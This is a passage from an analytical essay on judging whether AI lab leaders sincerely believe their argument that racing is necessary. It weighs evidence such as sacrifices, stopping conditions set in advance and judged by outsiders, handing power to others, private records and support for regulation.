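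A sincere leader may also refuse to make a sacrifice because it would harm the mission. Fudan University notes that Anthropic has used this argument against stopping alone. Suppose that, because of such reasoning, only 6% of sincere leaders and 2% of rhetorical ones would ever stop alone. If a leader is initially 50% likely to be sincere, stopping alone would raise that probability to 75%, but not stopping would lower it only to 49%. Critics who treat a lab's failure to stop alone as proof of bad faith are therefore overstating weak evidence. But if a leader concludes that every sacrifice would harm the mission, the claim of sincerity becomes impossible to test.

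Self-persuaded leaders are harder to detect because they believe what they say and will make sacrifices for it. Suppose an observer thinks a leader is equally likely to be sincere, self-persuaded or rhetorical, and that 60%, 50% and 20% of such leaders, respectively, would make a particular sacrifice. If the leader makes it, the chance that they are rhetorical falls from 33% to 15%, but there is still a 38% chance that they are self-persuaded, compared with 46% that they are sincere. According to Dubach, Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. This weakens the suspicion that they want to be rich, but does little to prevent self-persuasion, since a founder who plans to give a fortune away can easily come to think that a larger one would do more good.

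Outsiders also see only part of the evidence, and companies choose much of it. A lab will announce that it delayed a launch for safety, but not that it refused to delay one. Wang and colleagues could award points only for what companies had published. Musk's lawsuit also makes OpenAI look worse than Anthropic because it exposed private arguments among OpenAI's founders, while those among Anthropic's founders remain unseen. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* suggests paying attention to "natural" signals, which organisations produce in ordinary business. Examples include job advertisements and the division of computing power between teams. The second would be very informative if labs published it.

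### Which indicators survive

Stopping conditions are the most reliable of these indicators, provided that someone outside the company decides whether they apply. A company can profit from announcing a condition, but it may lose far more by stopping than it gained from the publicity. The leader chose the condition in advance, which makes it harder to claim later that honoring it would harm the mission, though new evidence can occasionally justify a change. Self-persuasion is also less of a problem, because the leader doesn't decide whether the condition has been met.

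Giving power to others remains a useful indicator for similar reasons, but only if those people have their own sources of information and the leader accepts their refusals. Neither condition held for OpenAI's board in 2023. Leaders who have persuaded themselves might gladly hand over such power because they expect everyone to agree, but the company would still be under better control than before.

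Private records from before a decision help distinguish sincere justifications from publicity and from reasons leaders have talked themselves into, especially when a court rather than the company selects the records. Such records are rare, and they show what leaders believed at the time rather than what they would do now. Large sacrifices remain credible evidence of sincerity if the company keeps making them after the consequences are clear and no simpler explanation fits. The refusal to the Pentagon meets that standard fairly well, but it is evidence of sincerity about military use, not about the need to race.

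Consistency, tolerance of dissent and support for regulation in general are much weaker indicators of sincerity, because a leader whose justifications are only rhetorical can show all three while giving up little. Support for a specific bill is a stronger indicator if the bill would soon stop the company's own model and has a real chance of passing.

None of the three companies is known to have given an outsider the power to stop its next training run. Until a company or a law gives an outsider that power, the best of these tests remains untried on the decision most important to the necessity argument.
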